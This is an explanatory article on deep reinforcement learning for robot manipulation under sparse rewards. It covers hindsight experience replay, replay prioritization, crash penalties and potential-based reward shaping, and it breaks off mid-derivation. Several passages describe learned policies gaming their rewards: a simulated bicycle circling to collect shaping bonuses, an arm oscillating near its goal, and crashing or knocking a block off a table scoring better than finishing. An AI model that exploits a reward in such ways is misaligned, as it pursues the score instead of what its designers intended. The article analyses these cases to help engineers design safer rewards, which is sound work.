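# Safety and reliability of deep reinforcement learning for robotic manipulation under sparse rewards

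## What is being learned, and what do "safe" and "reliable" mean here?

Robotic manipulation is the use of a robot arm or hand to move and rearrange objects, such as picking a part out of a bin, stacking boxes or pushing a plug into a socket. Engineers can program these motions by hand or compute them from a model of the robot and its surroundings. In reinforcement learning, the robot instead makes many attempts and receives a numerical reward based on what happens, and an algorithm adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks store what the algorithm has learned. The best-known successes of deep reinforcement learning came from games and simulations, where experience is easy to collect. Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that collecting experience by trial and error in the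 physical world is often inefficient, unsafe or both.

The robot learns a policy, a function that maps its observations to its next action.

### One task, written as a decision process

Suppose a robot arm at a table has to put a cube on a block and let go. Two public simulations have similar tasks. In ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.stack_cube*, an arm stacks a red 4 cm cube on a green one. In the Farama Foundation's *Pick And Place*, an arm moves a block to a target point on the table or in the air.

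The state is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, including the angles and speeds of the robot's joints and the position, rotation and speed of each object. A policy rarely receives all of it. The Farama task supplies 25 numbers, including the positions of the gripper and block, the offset between them and the opening of the fingers. A real robot more often works from camera images and its own joint readings. Roboticists commonly treat such an observation as the full state, although a camera image, for example, does not show how hard the fingers are squeezing an object.

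An action is what the robot does in one time step. In the Farama task, it is four numbers, three for a small displacement of the gripper and one for the fingers, and the policy outputs a new set 25 times a second. An episode is one attempt, which starts with the cube and block in their starting places and ends at success, failure or a time limit. Both simulations end an episode after 50 steps by default, which in the Farama task is two seconds of robot time.

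After each action the robot receives a reward $r_t$. The policy should do well over the whole episode, so the quantity to maximise is the discounted return, the sum of the rewards still to come with later ones counting for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), an influential early paper on sparse rewards in manipulation, set it to 0.98. The value function $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. When the gripper is holding the cube just above the block, lowering the cube has a high value and flinging it sideways has a low one. States, actions, starting conditions, physics, reward and discount together make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form of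 the problem.

### Two ways to write the reward

A sparse reward for the cube task contains only the success test:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the cube is on the block after the step} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A dense reward gives graded feedback. The simplest version is the negative distance between the cube and the place where it should end up:

$$r_t = -\lVert p_{\text{cube}} - p_{\text{goal}} \rVert$$

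If the arm carries the cube from 20 cm to 15 cm from its target, the dense reward rises from −0.20 to −0.15, while the sparse reward stays at −1. But this distance-based reward does not change while the empty gripper approaches the cube, because the cube has not moved yet. ManiSkill's dense reward addresses this by scoring the task in stages. The arm earns up to 2 points for bringing the gripper near the cube, 4 to 5 for holding the cube (more as it nears its place), 6 to 7 once the cube sits on the other cube (more for open fingers and a cube at rest), and 8 for success. Someone had to choose those stages and point values, and a different task would need different ones.

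Sparse rewards are attractive mainly because they avoid the work of designing graded ones. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained robots on a dozen assembly and handling tasks with a reward of 1 on completion and 0 otherwise, because graded rewards are slow to design, specific to each task and infeasible for some complex tasks. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, used −1 per step, 0 at a successful end and a large penalty at a failed one. This scheme fits essentially any task whose outcome a person can label. With sparse rewards, however, a robot that never succeeds by chance has almost nothing to learn from.

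### How the policy improves

Many methods currently used on robots are off-policy actor-critic methods. The actor is the policy $\pi$, and the critic is a second network that estimates $Q$. Andrychowicz and colleagues used a plain version called DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradients), which repeats four operations.

The robot acts with random noise added to the policy's output. Without the noise, it would keep repeating what it already does. The software stores each step in a replay buffer as a transition, which consists of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Many of these transitions come from older policies. The method is "off-policy", meaning it can still learn from them, which saves considerable time on a real robot.

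Then comes the critic. For a stored transition $(s, a, r, s')$ the algorithm computes a target known as the Bellman target,

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s')),$$

and adjusts the critic so that $Q(s,a)$ moves closer to $y$. In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of where it leads. In the cube task the action that completes the stack has value 0, if the cube then stays put. The action before it has value −1 + 0.98 × 0 = −1, and the one before that −1 + 0.98 × (−1) = −1.98. Information about success thus spreads backwards from the end of the episode, a step at a time, and it can only start to spread once the buffer contains a success. To keep the target from shifting with every adjustment, implementations compute it with a slowly changing copy of the network.

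Last, the algorithm changes the actor so that its actions get higher scores from the critic. The actor learns from these scores rather than directly from the reward, so if the critic overrates an action, the actor will drift towards it until new experience corrects the estimate. Luo and colleagues' method follows the same steps but adds a bonus for keeping actions varied. Half of each training batch comes from stored human data and half from the robot's own recent attempts.

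### Where the method is in use

That human data is mostly demonstrations, which are recordings of the task being performed, usually by a person steering the robot. *DexPIE* (2026) lists steering devices that include a second "leader" arm that the robot copies, virtual-reality equipment and exoskeletons. A simulator is a program that computes how the robot and objects would move, so failed attempts use only computing time. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large pretrained policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Amin and colleagues trained one that accepts prompts such as "make me an espresso" and produces joint and gripper commands at 50 per second.

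One way to get a policy onto a real arm is to train it in simulation and then transfer it. According to Tang and colleagues, this has worked for manipulation where engineers can design a dense reward in advance, as in grasping, assembly or turning an object within the hand. They say it has worked less well for more varied tasks such as pick-and-place, which includes the cube task. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), which combines real-robot learning with human takeovers, treats simulation as helpful for a 16-joint hand but not sufficient without adaptation on the real hardware.

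Training directly on one robot used to take too long to be practical. With their system HIL-SERL, Luo and colleagues trained policies in 1 to 2.5 hours for most tasks and 6 hours for fitting a timing belt, with a person correcting the robot during training. The policies succeeded in every evaluation trial. Later work has shortened training further. In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), the average time over five tasks fell from 80.7 to 63.0 minutes. In *Res-HIL* (2026), a policy with some pretraining reached 100% success on an easy peg-in-hole task after ten minutes on the robot. In the same experiments, however, HIL-SERL solved neither of the two cable tasks, so near-perfect results on one set of tasks do not automatically carry over to another.

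The newest approach improves a VLA with reinforcement learning. Amin and colleagues let the robot attempt a task, had people label each outcome, trained a value function to predict the number of steps left until success, and then retrained the VLA with an extra input that marks which actions did better than expected. Final success rates were above 90% on all their tasks except the most varied laundry folding. Several groups now take similar approaches, according to the related work section of *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026), and *RL Token* (2026) applies online reinforcement learning on top of a VLA.

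### Four things that a success rate merges

NIST, the US standards institute, uses a standard ISO definition of reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". Amin and colleagues ran their espresso policy for 13 hours straight, which is evidence of reliability over a time interval but doesn't show whether the policy would do as well under other conditions, such as in a different kitchen. On safety, JD Supra's *New NIST AI framework offers guidance on risk management and governance* paraphrases NIST as saying that AI systems should not harm people or property. A robot arm can be safe but unreliable if it never moves, or have a perfect success rate but be unsafe if it stacks the cube every time and knocks over whatever stands next to it.

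Most papers report a success rate, the share of episodes that pass the success test. At least four things can go wrong with a manipulation policy, and the success rate either leaves them out or doesn't distinguish between them.

A robot can damage parts during training, before there is a finished policy to evaluate. In one task, Luo and colleagues trained a robot to insert a solid-state drive into a motherboard, where a rough first push can ruin the contact pins. A robot moves partly at random early in training, so they needed a low-level controller that stays safe under random actions. The computer booted after the full assembly, which is decent evidence that its parts survived. But their main results table gives only training time, success rate and cycle time, so a policy that broke ten drives during training could still appear there with a 100% success rate.

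Damage in use happens once the policy is deployed, on equipment whose owner expects it to last. In the espresso task, the obvious examples are dropping the portafilter (the metal filter holder that locks into the machine) and spilling coffee.

The ordinary kind of failure is failure to finish, such as when time runs out with the cube still on the table. Most failures in Amin and colleagues' box-assembly task were of this kind. The policy was making progress toward a finished box when it hit the time limit.

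Finishing by an unacceptable route is the hardest of the four to notice, because the end state looks right. The arm may have slammed the cube down with too much force or put the wrong cube on the block. *Res-HIL* uses a strict success test that requires the robot to make the insertion edge first. Some trials finished another way and were counted as failures, which brought one of the reported success rates down to 84%. A looser test would have given a higher rate for the same behavior.

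ManiSkill's success test shows how little of this a sparse reward contains. The cube must be on the other cube, at rest and out of the gripper. The test has no term for contact force, for collisions or for the path of the arm. Applied to the cube task, with a reward of −1 per step until success, 50 steps and $\gamma$ = 0.98, such a test gives these returns:

| Episode | Steps at −1 | Discounted return |
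|---|---|---|
| Arm places the cube gently | 20 | −16.6 |
| Arm slams the cube down and dents the block | 15 | −13.1 |
| Arm never touches the cube | 50 | −31.8 |
| Arm hits the table, bends a finger and cannot go on | 50 | −31.8 |

The episode with the bent finger scores the same as doing nothing. The dent doesn't lower the score, and the violent episode even scores higher than the gentle one because it is five steps shorter. Of the four kinds of trouble, only failure to finish affects the reward. Force affects the score only when it spoils the outcome, as when Luo and colleagues' robot pressed a memory card slightly too hard and the card tilted in the gripper.

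A designer can make the success test stricter so that it counts some faults as failures. When Amin and colleagues counted a folded shirt as a success only if its collar was centred and facing up, two rounds of 600 attempts each brought the policy to 97% success from a starting position where it had often failed. This works for faults that someone has anticipated and that a person or a sensor can detect, but it still gives every failure the same label. In the espresso task, a dropped portafilter and a drink that took longer than 200 seconds both count as failed episodes and incur the same penalty, although only the dropped portafilter may call for a repair. Distinguishing them requires a safety constraint, which is a separate measure of cost with its own limit, alongside the reward.

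## Why are sparse-reward tasks hard and risky to learn?

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. An untrained arm moves more or less at random, and its task is to put a cube on a block. Suppose the gripper reaches the cube in one episode out of 10 and, having reached it, gets a proper grip one time in 50. Having gripped the cube, the arm lifts it one time in 10, and having lifted it, sets it down on the block one time in 20. The chance that all four happen in the same episode is

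$$0.1 \times 0.02 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.00001,$$

so the first success should come after 100,000 episodes on average. At 10 seconds each, that is about 278 hours of continuous motion. If one episode in 2,000 also includes a collision that damages something, about 50 such collisions will happen before the robot earns its first reward.

The average somewhat understates how long the wait can be. At these odds, 100,000 episodes have a 37% chance of producing no success, and a team would need to plan for about 300,000 episodes and 150 collisions to be 95% sure of seeing one. Because the sparse reward doesn't account for damage, nothing lowers the collision rate before the first success.

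A robot can take a very long time to reach its first sparse reward because the odds against completing each part of the task multiply. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Manipulation Tasks with Sparse Feedback* (Manela, 2020) treats a manipulation task as a chain of sub-tasks. If the robot must complete the whole chain by chance before it gets any reward, the expected time is the product of the expected times of the sub-tasks. If it can learn them one after another, the expected time is roughly their sum. In the paper's example, the four sub-tasks take 10, 50, 10 and 20 attempts, which gives a product of 100,000 and a sum of 90. Ninety attempts would produce only one lucky success at each sub-task, far short of mastery, but the difference shows how much rewarding the robot before it finishes the whole task could help.

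### Before and after the first success

Until the first success, the learning algorithm has no direction in which to improve. Suppose every reward in the replay buffer is −1. The Bellman target for every action is then −1 plus the discounted value of the next state, and with a discount factor of 0.98 the only value that fits everywhere is

$$Q = -\frac{1}{1-\gamma} = -50,$$

because −1 + 0.98 × (−50) = −50. The critic therefore drifts towards −50 for every action, whether the action moves the gripper towards the cube or into the table. The actor improves by following the slope of the critic's score, and a flat surface has no slope. A real neural network is never perfectly flat, but at this stage its bumps come from its random starting weights and from noise in training, and they have nothing to do with the cube.

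After the first success, a different difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions contributed to the reward. This is hard because value spreads back from the success only one step at a time.

A rare reward can take a long time to affect the value estimates for the steps that led to it. Andrychowicz and colleagues kept a million transitions in their replay buffer and drew them in random batches of 128. If one transition in a full buffer carries the reward, it appears in about one batch out of 7,800. The transition before it can only benefit once the algorithm draws it in a later batch, which takes about another 7,800 batches. For a chain of 20 steps, the waits add up to roughly 156,000 batches, more than a third of the 400,000 in their whole training schedule. The true figure also depends on how much the network generalizes between similar states, which speeds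 up learning, and on the slowly changing copy of the critic that supplies the targets, which slows it down. Still, a single success in a large buffer is clearly a weak signal. Filling part of the buffer with successful demonstrations, as Luo and colleagues do, helps with both difficulties.

### Hindsight experience replay

Suppose the arm tries to push a cube to a spot on its right and the cube ends up 12 cm to the left. The attempt failed, but it still shows how to push a cube 12 cm to the left. Hindsight experience replay (HER), which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains on such episodes as if the result had been the goal.

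HER only makes sense if the robot can pursue more than one goal, so the goal $g$ becomes an extra input. The policy is now $\pi(s,g)$ and the value function $Q(s,a,g)$. In the same state, the robot can act differently depending on where somebody wants the cube. Each goal comes with a predicate $f_g(s)$, a yes-or-no test that equals 1 if state $s$ satisfies the goal and 0 if it does not. For moving an object, the goal is a point in space and the test is whether the object lies within some tolerance $\epsilon$ of it:

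$$f_g(s) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \lVert g - s_{\text{object}} \rVert \le \epsilon, \qquad r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } f_g(s') = 1 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $s'$ is the state after the action. HER needs one more ingredient, a function $m(s)$ that takes any state and returns a goal which that state satisfies. Here it just reads off the object's position.

The algorithm then repeats these steps:

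1. Pick a goal $g$ and a starting state, and run one episode with the policy $\pi(s,g)$ plus some random noise.
2. Store every transition in the replay buffer together with $g$ and its reward. In a failed episode the rewards are all −1.
3. Pick one or more substitute goals from what the robot did achieve. The simplest choice is $m(s_T)$, the position of the object at the end of the episode.
4. Store every transition again with the substitute goal $g'$ in place of $g$, and compute the reward afresh. The final transition now has reward 0.
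5. Train the critic and the actor on random batches that mix both kinds of transition.

Relabelling changes the goal and the reward but keeps the recorded states and actions. This is valid because the same actions move the cube in the same way whatever the robot's goal. However, the robot chose those actions for the old goal, and its policy might have chosen others for the new one. An on-policy method cannot use this data because it can learn only from actions that its current policy produced. An off-policy method can use it because its Bellman target needs only the recorded transition and the action that the current policy would take next, which can be computed for the new goal.

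The buffer now contains rewards from the first episode. At first these are for goals the arm reaches by accident, such as moving a cube a few centimetres. As the policy improves, the cube travels further and the substitute goals become harder, which gives the robot a kind of curriculum without anyone designing it. Because the network takes the goal as an input, what it learns from accidental goals can carry over to the intended ones.

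### What HER achieved in 2017

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested hindsight experience replay (HER) on a simple bit-flipping task. The state is a row of $n$ bits, each action flips one of them, and the reward is −1 until the row matches a target row. A plain deep Q-network (DQN), an off-policy method for problems with a fixed list of actions, solved the task only up to 13 bits, or 8,192 possible states. With HER, DQN easily solved it with 50 bits, or more than a quadrillion states. Andrychowicz and colleagues argue from this example that better exploration alone is not enough, because no agent could visit a useful fraction of so many states.

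They then simulated a Fetch robot, an arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper, on three tasks. In pushing, the arm keeps its fingers locked and moves a box to a point on the table. In sliding, it hits a puck so that the puck stops at a point beyond the arm's reach. In pick-and-place, it carries a box to a point in the air. An episode counted as a success if the object ended within 7 cm of the goal, or 20 cm for sliding. DDPG, the actor-critic method described earlier, solved none of the tasks alone. With HER, it solved all three almost perfectly, averaged over five training runs.

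The experiment also included count-based exploration, which rewards the robot for visiting unfamiliar situations. The software divides the relative position of object and target into grid cells and adds a bonus of $\alpha/\sqrt{N}$ to the reward, where $N$ is the number of earlier visits to the cell. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried eleven sizes of bonus and four sizes of cell. The best combination made some progress on sliding and none on the other two tasks. This was a fair test of one simple exploration bonus, but it doesn't rule out others.

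In the pick-and-place experiment, half of the training episodes began with the box already in the gripper, because no policy learned the task without this help. With the invented numbers from the start of this section, skipping the reach and the grasp raises the chance of success in those episodes from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200, and the first success should come after about 400 episodes instead of 100,000. So HER did not overcome the whole chain of unlikely events in that experiment. According to a footnote in the paper, the head start later turned out to be unnecessary if some goals lie on the table and others in the air, presumably because the arm can push the box to the goals on the table.

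HER also helped when the goal was the same in every episode, but training was faster with many goals. The paper therefore recommends varying the goal even if only one matters. One policy trained with HER later ran on a physical arm. Simple distance-based rewards failed on all three tasks, with or without HER.

A further experiment compared ways of choosing the substitute goals. The "final" strategy uses only the last state of the episode. The "future" strategy picks $k$ random states that came later in the same episode than the transition being replayed. The "episode" strategy picks states from anywhere in the episode, and "random" picks them from everything the robot has ever experienced. Every strategy except "random" worked for pushing and pick-and-place. Only "future" solved sliding almost perfectly, and it did best with $k$ at 4 or 8. With $k = 4$, four fifths of the training data have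 substitute goals. Above 8, performance fell because too little of the data still had the robot's original goals.

### Choosing what to replay

Plain HER treats all failed episodes as equally useful. Later researchers kept the relabelling but changed how likely each transition is to be sampled for training. The standard measure for setting these odds is the temporal-difference (TD) error, the gap between the critic's current estimate and its Bellman target. A large gap suggests there is still something to learn from that transition.

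*Hindsight Goal Ranking on Replay Buffer for Sparse Reward Environment* (Luu and Yoo, 2021) compared four such schemes with plain HER on simulated Fetch tasks. Prioritized experience replay (PER) favours single transitions with a large TD error. Maximum entropy-regularized prioritization (MEP) favours episodes with goals that are rare in the buffer. Energy-based prioritization (EBP) favours episodes in which the object gained a lot of energy, on the reasoning that a robot must do work on an object to move it. The paper's own scheme, hindsight goal ranking (HGR), uses the TD error to pick an episode and then the substitute goal within it. The table gives the number of time steps each method needed to reach a given success rate.

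| Method | Pick-and-place, 95% | Pushing, 95% | Sliding, 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain HER | 1,180,000 | 925,000 | 665,000 |
| PER | 625,000 | 515,000 | 710,000 |
| MEP | 790,000 | 370,000 | 755,000 |
| EBP | 340,000 | 225,000 | 930,000 |
| HGR | 335,000 | 190,000 | 545,000 |

Every scheme beats plain HER on pushing and pick-and-place, some by a factor of three to five. On sliding, however, three of the four schemes needed more experience than plain HER to reach 45%, and EBP needed 40% more. The best method ended at only 56.9% on sliding, against 41.1% for plain HER. HGR barely beats the much simpler EBP on pick-and-place, and it takes about four times as long to train as plain HER.

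That might still be worthwhile on a physical robot, since computing time costs less than robot time and doesn't break anything. The pick-and-place figures correspond to 23,600 episodes of 50 steps for plain HER and 6,700 for HGR. At the invented rate of one damaging collision per 2,000 episodes, plain HER would cause about 12 collisions and HGR about 3. Both totals are far below 50, but even 3 damaging collisions would be undesirable on an expensive arm.

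Luu and Yoo also tested the two halves of their scheme separately. Choosing goals well mattered more for pushing, and choosing episodes well mattered more for pick-and-place. I would not rely on the exact numbers, though.

In this test, plain HER reached 31.59% on pushing after a million steps, but it reached 93% in the main results after the same amount of training. The paper does not explain the difference.

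Because an arm cannot move a cube without touching it, contact seems a useful signal for choosing which episodes to replay. Sayar, Bing and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Energy Based Hindsight Experience Prioritization*, put touch sensors on both fingers of a simulated gripper. They found that the largest forces during exploration tend to come from the gripper hitting the table or pressing down on top of the object, so a scheme that favours high force would replay those episodes most often. They therefore multiply the force by the distance the object moved in that step, so that pressing on an object without moving it counts for nothing, and pass the result through a function that levels off at high values. Their method beat the earlier schemes on pushing and pick-and-place, but it only changes how often the algorithm replays a violent episode, not the reward for that episode.

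### Where relabelling breaks down

HER needs the function $m(s)$, which reads an achieved goal off a state, and a rule that can score any episode against any goal. Both are trivial to provide when the goal is a position and a simulator supplies the coordinates, but harder when a person watches the robot and labels the outcome. For example, if the person labels an attempt to make espresso a "failure", the algorithm can't tell from the label which other goal the episode achieved. Written instructions raise a similar problem. *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2022) points out that HER treats every visited state as a possible goal, while most states of a moving arm don't correspond to any instruction a person would give. It proposes finding moments when the robot interacts with an object and attaching a suitable instruction to them.

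A goal can also specify more than the task requires. If the substitute goal is the complete final state, it includes every joint angle and the gripper opening, so the robot learns to reproduce a pose even though the task only concerned the cube. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) addresses this by relabelling with a set of acceptable states, defined by a query that specifies which parts of the state matter.

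The more damaging limitation for manipulation appears when the robot never touches the object. The object then ends the episode where it started, its position becomes the substitute goal, and every step earns a reward of 0 for a goal that was already met. Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* why this harms learning. When an object is already at its goal, the best policy is to keep away from it, but in almost every real episode the object is somewhere else and the robot has to touch it. Early in training, the robot leaves the object untouched in most episodes, so the buffer fills with rewarded examples of the wrong behaviour.

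Manela tested this in simple two-dimensional simulations in which a hand or an arm throws a ball at a target. Even when the ball started in the hand in half of the episodes, plain HER had a success rate near zero, and its critic predicted higher returns than the robot achieved. Adding a one-line filter, which discards a relabelled transition if the substitute goal was already satisfied before the action, raised success on all three versions of the task. When the ball always started outside the hand, plain HER never succeeded, and Manela had to train the stages in order, first bringing the hand to the ball and then the ball to the target. HER shortens the search within a stage, but it doesn't teach the robot to grasp the ball before throwing it.

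An object's movement does not always show that the robot has interacted with it, because some objects move by themselves. In air hockey, for example, the puck slides whether or not the robot hits it. Chuck and colleagues train a model to predict the next state of each object with and without the others present. If removing the gripper would change the puck's predicted motion, the gripper has interacted with it. Relabelling only the episodes that contain such interactions made learning up to four times as sample-efficient in their simulated tasks. However, the method needs an accurate model of contact, which is hard to learn.

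Reaching a place is also different from staying there. If an arm sweeps a cube across the table, every point on the way can serve as a substitute goal, although the arm never stopped at any of them. *Learning Distance-Conditioned Object Transport for Humanoid Loco-Manipulation from a Single Motion Clip* (2026) raises this problem for a humanoid that learns to carry objects by imitating one recording. Changing the goal label to a halfway point does not add the missing action of putting the object down there. The problem is worst in imitation, where the policy copies the recorded action regardless of how good it is. A critic can at least learn from the −1 rewards that follow when the cube moves past the goal, but it still needs some experience of stopping.

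### Credit for a dangerous route

HER can also make a risky action look safe. Suppose the quickest way to a goal leads through a narrow gap where the arm gets stuck three times out of four. Relabelling gives each episode a goal that the arm reached, which is on the far side if it got through and inside the gap if it got stuck. Every relabelled episode with a goal on the far side is therefore a success. *USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) calls this survivorship bias and compares the result to running red lights.

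For example, suppose the step into the gap is drawn 100 times, with $k = 4$ and the far side as the original goal each time. Twenty draws keep their original goal, and 5 of these get through while 15 get stuck. Of the 80 relabelled draws, 20 get through, and we assume that all 20 now have the far side as their goal. The other 60 have goals inside the gap, so they don't count towards the far-side goal. For that goal, the critic trains on 25 passages and 15 failures, so the gap appears passable 62.5% of the time when the true rate is 25%.

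Schramm and colleagues derive the distortion in general. Leaving out some of their conditions, the probability of the next state $s'$ among samples relabelled with goal $g$ is

$$f(s' \mid s,a,g) = \frac{f(g \mid s')}{f(g \mid s,a)}\, f(s' \mid s,a).$$

The last factor is the true probability. The fraction is the probability of reaching the goal once the robot is in $s'$, divided by the probability beforehand. For the arm that gets through, the fraction is 1/0.25 = 4, and 4 × 0.25 = 1, so relabelled data alone would make the gap look completely safe. In the paper's toy example, a robot crosses a grid with squares that stop it 75% of the time. A robot trained with HER took the short route past them and had fewer successes and a lower reward than one trained with ordinary Q-learning, which took the long way round. The paper's remedy is to train an extra network to estimate these goal probabilities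 and use them to give over-represented outcomes less weight.

How much this bias matters for a robot arm is debatable. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that HER does not have it when the same action in the same state always has the same result, and counts the usual robotic environments among these cases. That is reasonable for a simulator without added noise, but less so for hardware, where dust that no sensor measures can determine whether a cube slips, so the same action can have different results in states that look identical to the policy.

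Even in a deterministic environment, relabelling ignores damage. The success test checks only the cube's position. If the arm strikes the cube so hard that it chips and skids into a corner, the original episode earns −1 at every step. After relabelling, the same blow counts as a successful way to move a cube into that corner. A team could add a force penalty to the recomputed reward, but the reward would then no longer be the simple success test that made HER attractive.

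### Pressure towards the limits of the hardware

Once a policy succeeds reliably, a reward of −1 per step leaves only speed to improve. Schuck, Sorokin and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Learning Loco-Manipulation From SMPC Demonstrations With Sparse Offline-to-Online RL*, which studies robots that walk and handle objects at the same time. They trained a four-legged Spot robot with an arm to push a box, set a tyre upright and roll it, and a G1 humanoid to push a box. The reward was 0 at the goal and −1 per step elsewhere, with a large penalty for a crash.

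The robots learned nothing on these tasks from the sparse reward alone. Schuck and colleagues therefore added an automated expert, a planner that tries many short action sequences in simulation and keeps the best. Half of the early training data came from this planner, and the software stopped using it once the policy succeeded in 10% of its attempts. The policies then succeeded in 98% to 100% of attempts in simulation on Spot's three object-handling tasks. On the real Spot, they succeeded in 9 of 10 box pushes, 10 of 10 tyre uprightings and 8 of 10 tyre rollings. They also finished every task faster than the planner, in some cases by more than 50%.

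The size of the crash penalty shows how easily a sparse reward can make damage attractive. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that never reaches the goal collects −1 for ever, which adds up to −100. If a crash simply ended the episode, falling over at once would stop the losses and score far better than trying. Schuck and colleagues therefore set the penalty at −200. A crash after $T$ steps then gives a total of

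$$-100 - 100 \times 0.99^{T},$$

which is always worse than −100. But a crash here means only that the robot's body is at the wrong height or tilted too far. A hard knock against the tyre costs nothing unless the robot loses its balance.

For the rest, they rely on limits outside the reward. They write that policies trained on sparse rewards look for solutions that "push the physical limits of the platform". Their policy therefore outputs only changes to the current speed and joint targets, and the software caps both those changes and the resulting speeds. The faster finishing times fit their claim about sparse rewards, but the claim is a judgement from working with real hardware, not a measurement. Their ablations do not include a policy without the caps, so we can't tell from the paper how much harder such a policy would drive the motors.

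While the team was tuning the planner, Spot pushed the tyre along with its body. They considered this dangerous on a real robot, so they added a penalty for that contact to the planner's cost function. They did not add it to the learned policy's reward. The policy started from examples of careful behaviour, but once those examples left the buffer, nothing in its reward penalised leaning on the tyre.

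## When does reward shaping help, and when does it mislead?

Reward shaping adds reward terms that guide learning toward the task, so that the robot can improve before its first success. But the algorithm maximises the total reward, including the added terms, and the behaviour with the highest total may not be the one the designer wanted.

Take an arm that earns 1 for completing its task and nothing otherwise. The designer adds a bonus of 1 for every step toward the goal, and steps away from the goal cost nothing. From ten steps away, an arm that goes straight to the goal collects ten bonuses and the completion reward, which at a discount factor of 0.98 comes to about 10. An arm that steps forward and back again collects a bonus on every other step for as long as the episode lasts:

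$$1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2} = \frac{1}{1-0.9604} \approx 25.$$

Completing the task earns a reward of 1 but ends the episode, so the arm can collect no more bonuses. Even an arm one step from the goal earns more by backing away. With a time limit of 50 steps, the oscillating arm's total falls to about 16, which is still more than 10.

Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), when they trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded riding toward the goal but did not penalise riding away from it, and the bicycle circled near its starting point with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen quotes their account in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016).

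### A bonus that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer chooses a potential function $\Phi(s)$, which gives every state a number, usually higher for states closer to the goal. The bonus for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Adding this bonus to the original reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever $\Phi$ the designer picks. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses over an episode that visits the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$:

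$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big]+\big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big]+\dots+\big[\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\gamma^{N-1}\Phi(s_{N-1})\big] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and only the potentials at the two ends remain. If the episode never ends, discounting shrinks the later one to zero, and the total bonus is $-\Phi(s_0)$. This depends only on the starting state, which the robot does not choose. The bonus therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and does not change their ranking.

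In the example above, let $\Phi$ be minus the number of steps to the goal, so that $\Phi$ starts at −10. The arm that goes straight to the goal collects a total discounted bonus of 10. The oscillating arm gains 1.18 for each step forward and loses 0.80 for each step back, which adds up to the same discounted total. An arm that never moves gets 0.2 per step, again for the same total. Only the arm that reaches the goal also receives the completion reward.

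The same result shows up in the value function. Shaping changes it to $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$, which subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state and so leaves their ranking unchanged. Klassen's slides show that this holds for every policy, not only the best one, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

### When the episode ends

Real episodes end, which leaves the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$. The robot can influence where and when an episode ends, so this term can change which policy is best.

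Suppose the potential is 0 at the start, 9 when the arm holds the cube beside the block and 10 when the cube is on the block, and that an episode ends if the arm knocks the block off the table. An arm that does this after 5 steps, with the potential still at 9, finishes with a bonus of $0.98^5 \times 9 \approx 8.1$. An arm that places the cube properly after 20 steps gets a bonus of $0.98^{20} \times 10 \approx 6.7$, plus about 0.7 for completing the task. The total is 7.4, which is less than the arm gets by knocking the block off the table.

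The remedy is to set $\Phi$ to zero in every state where an episode can end. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives this as the only requirement on the potential when episodes have a finite length, and credits it to a 2017 paper by Grześ. The last step then subtracts whatever bonus the arm has built up, and it subtracts the same amount whether the arm succeeds or fails from a given potential. In the example, both episodes end with a total bonus of 0, and only the successful arm keeps its 0.7. The requirement also applies to states where the clock runs out, if the algorithm treats a time-out as a true end. A designer who uses distance to the goal as the potential can easily overlook time-out states, because the goal already has a potential of zero.

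### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also show that for any added bonus that is not potential-based, some task exists in which the bonus makes an inferior policy optimal. Such a bonus may still do no harm in a particular task with known physics and a known original reward, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. A designer therefore has to check the particular task before using such a bonus, but does not need this check for a potential-based one.

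### What the potential amounts to

Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that this kind of shaping does the same job as a good first guess at the value function. One learner receives the bonus and starts with all its values at zero. Another receives no bonus but starts with the value of each state and action set to $\Phi(s)$. Write $Q$ for the second learner's values and $Q' = Q - \Phi$ for the first learner's. After the same transition, the first learner's temporal-difference error is

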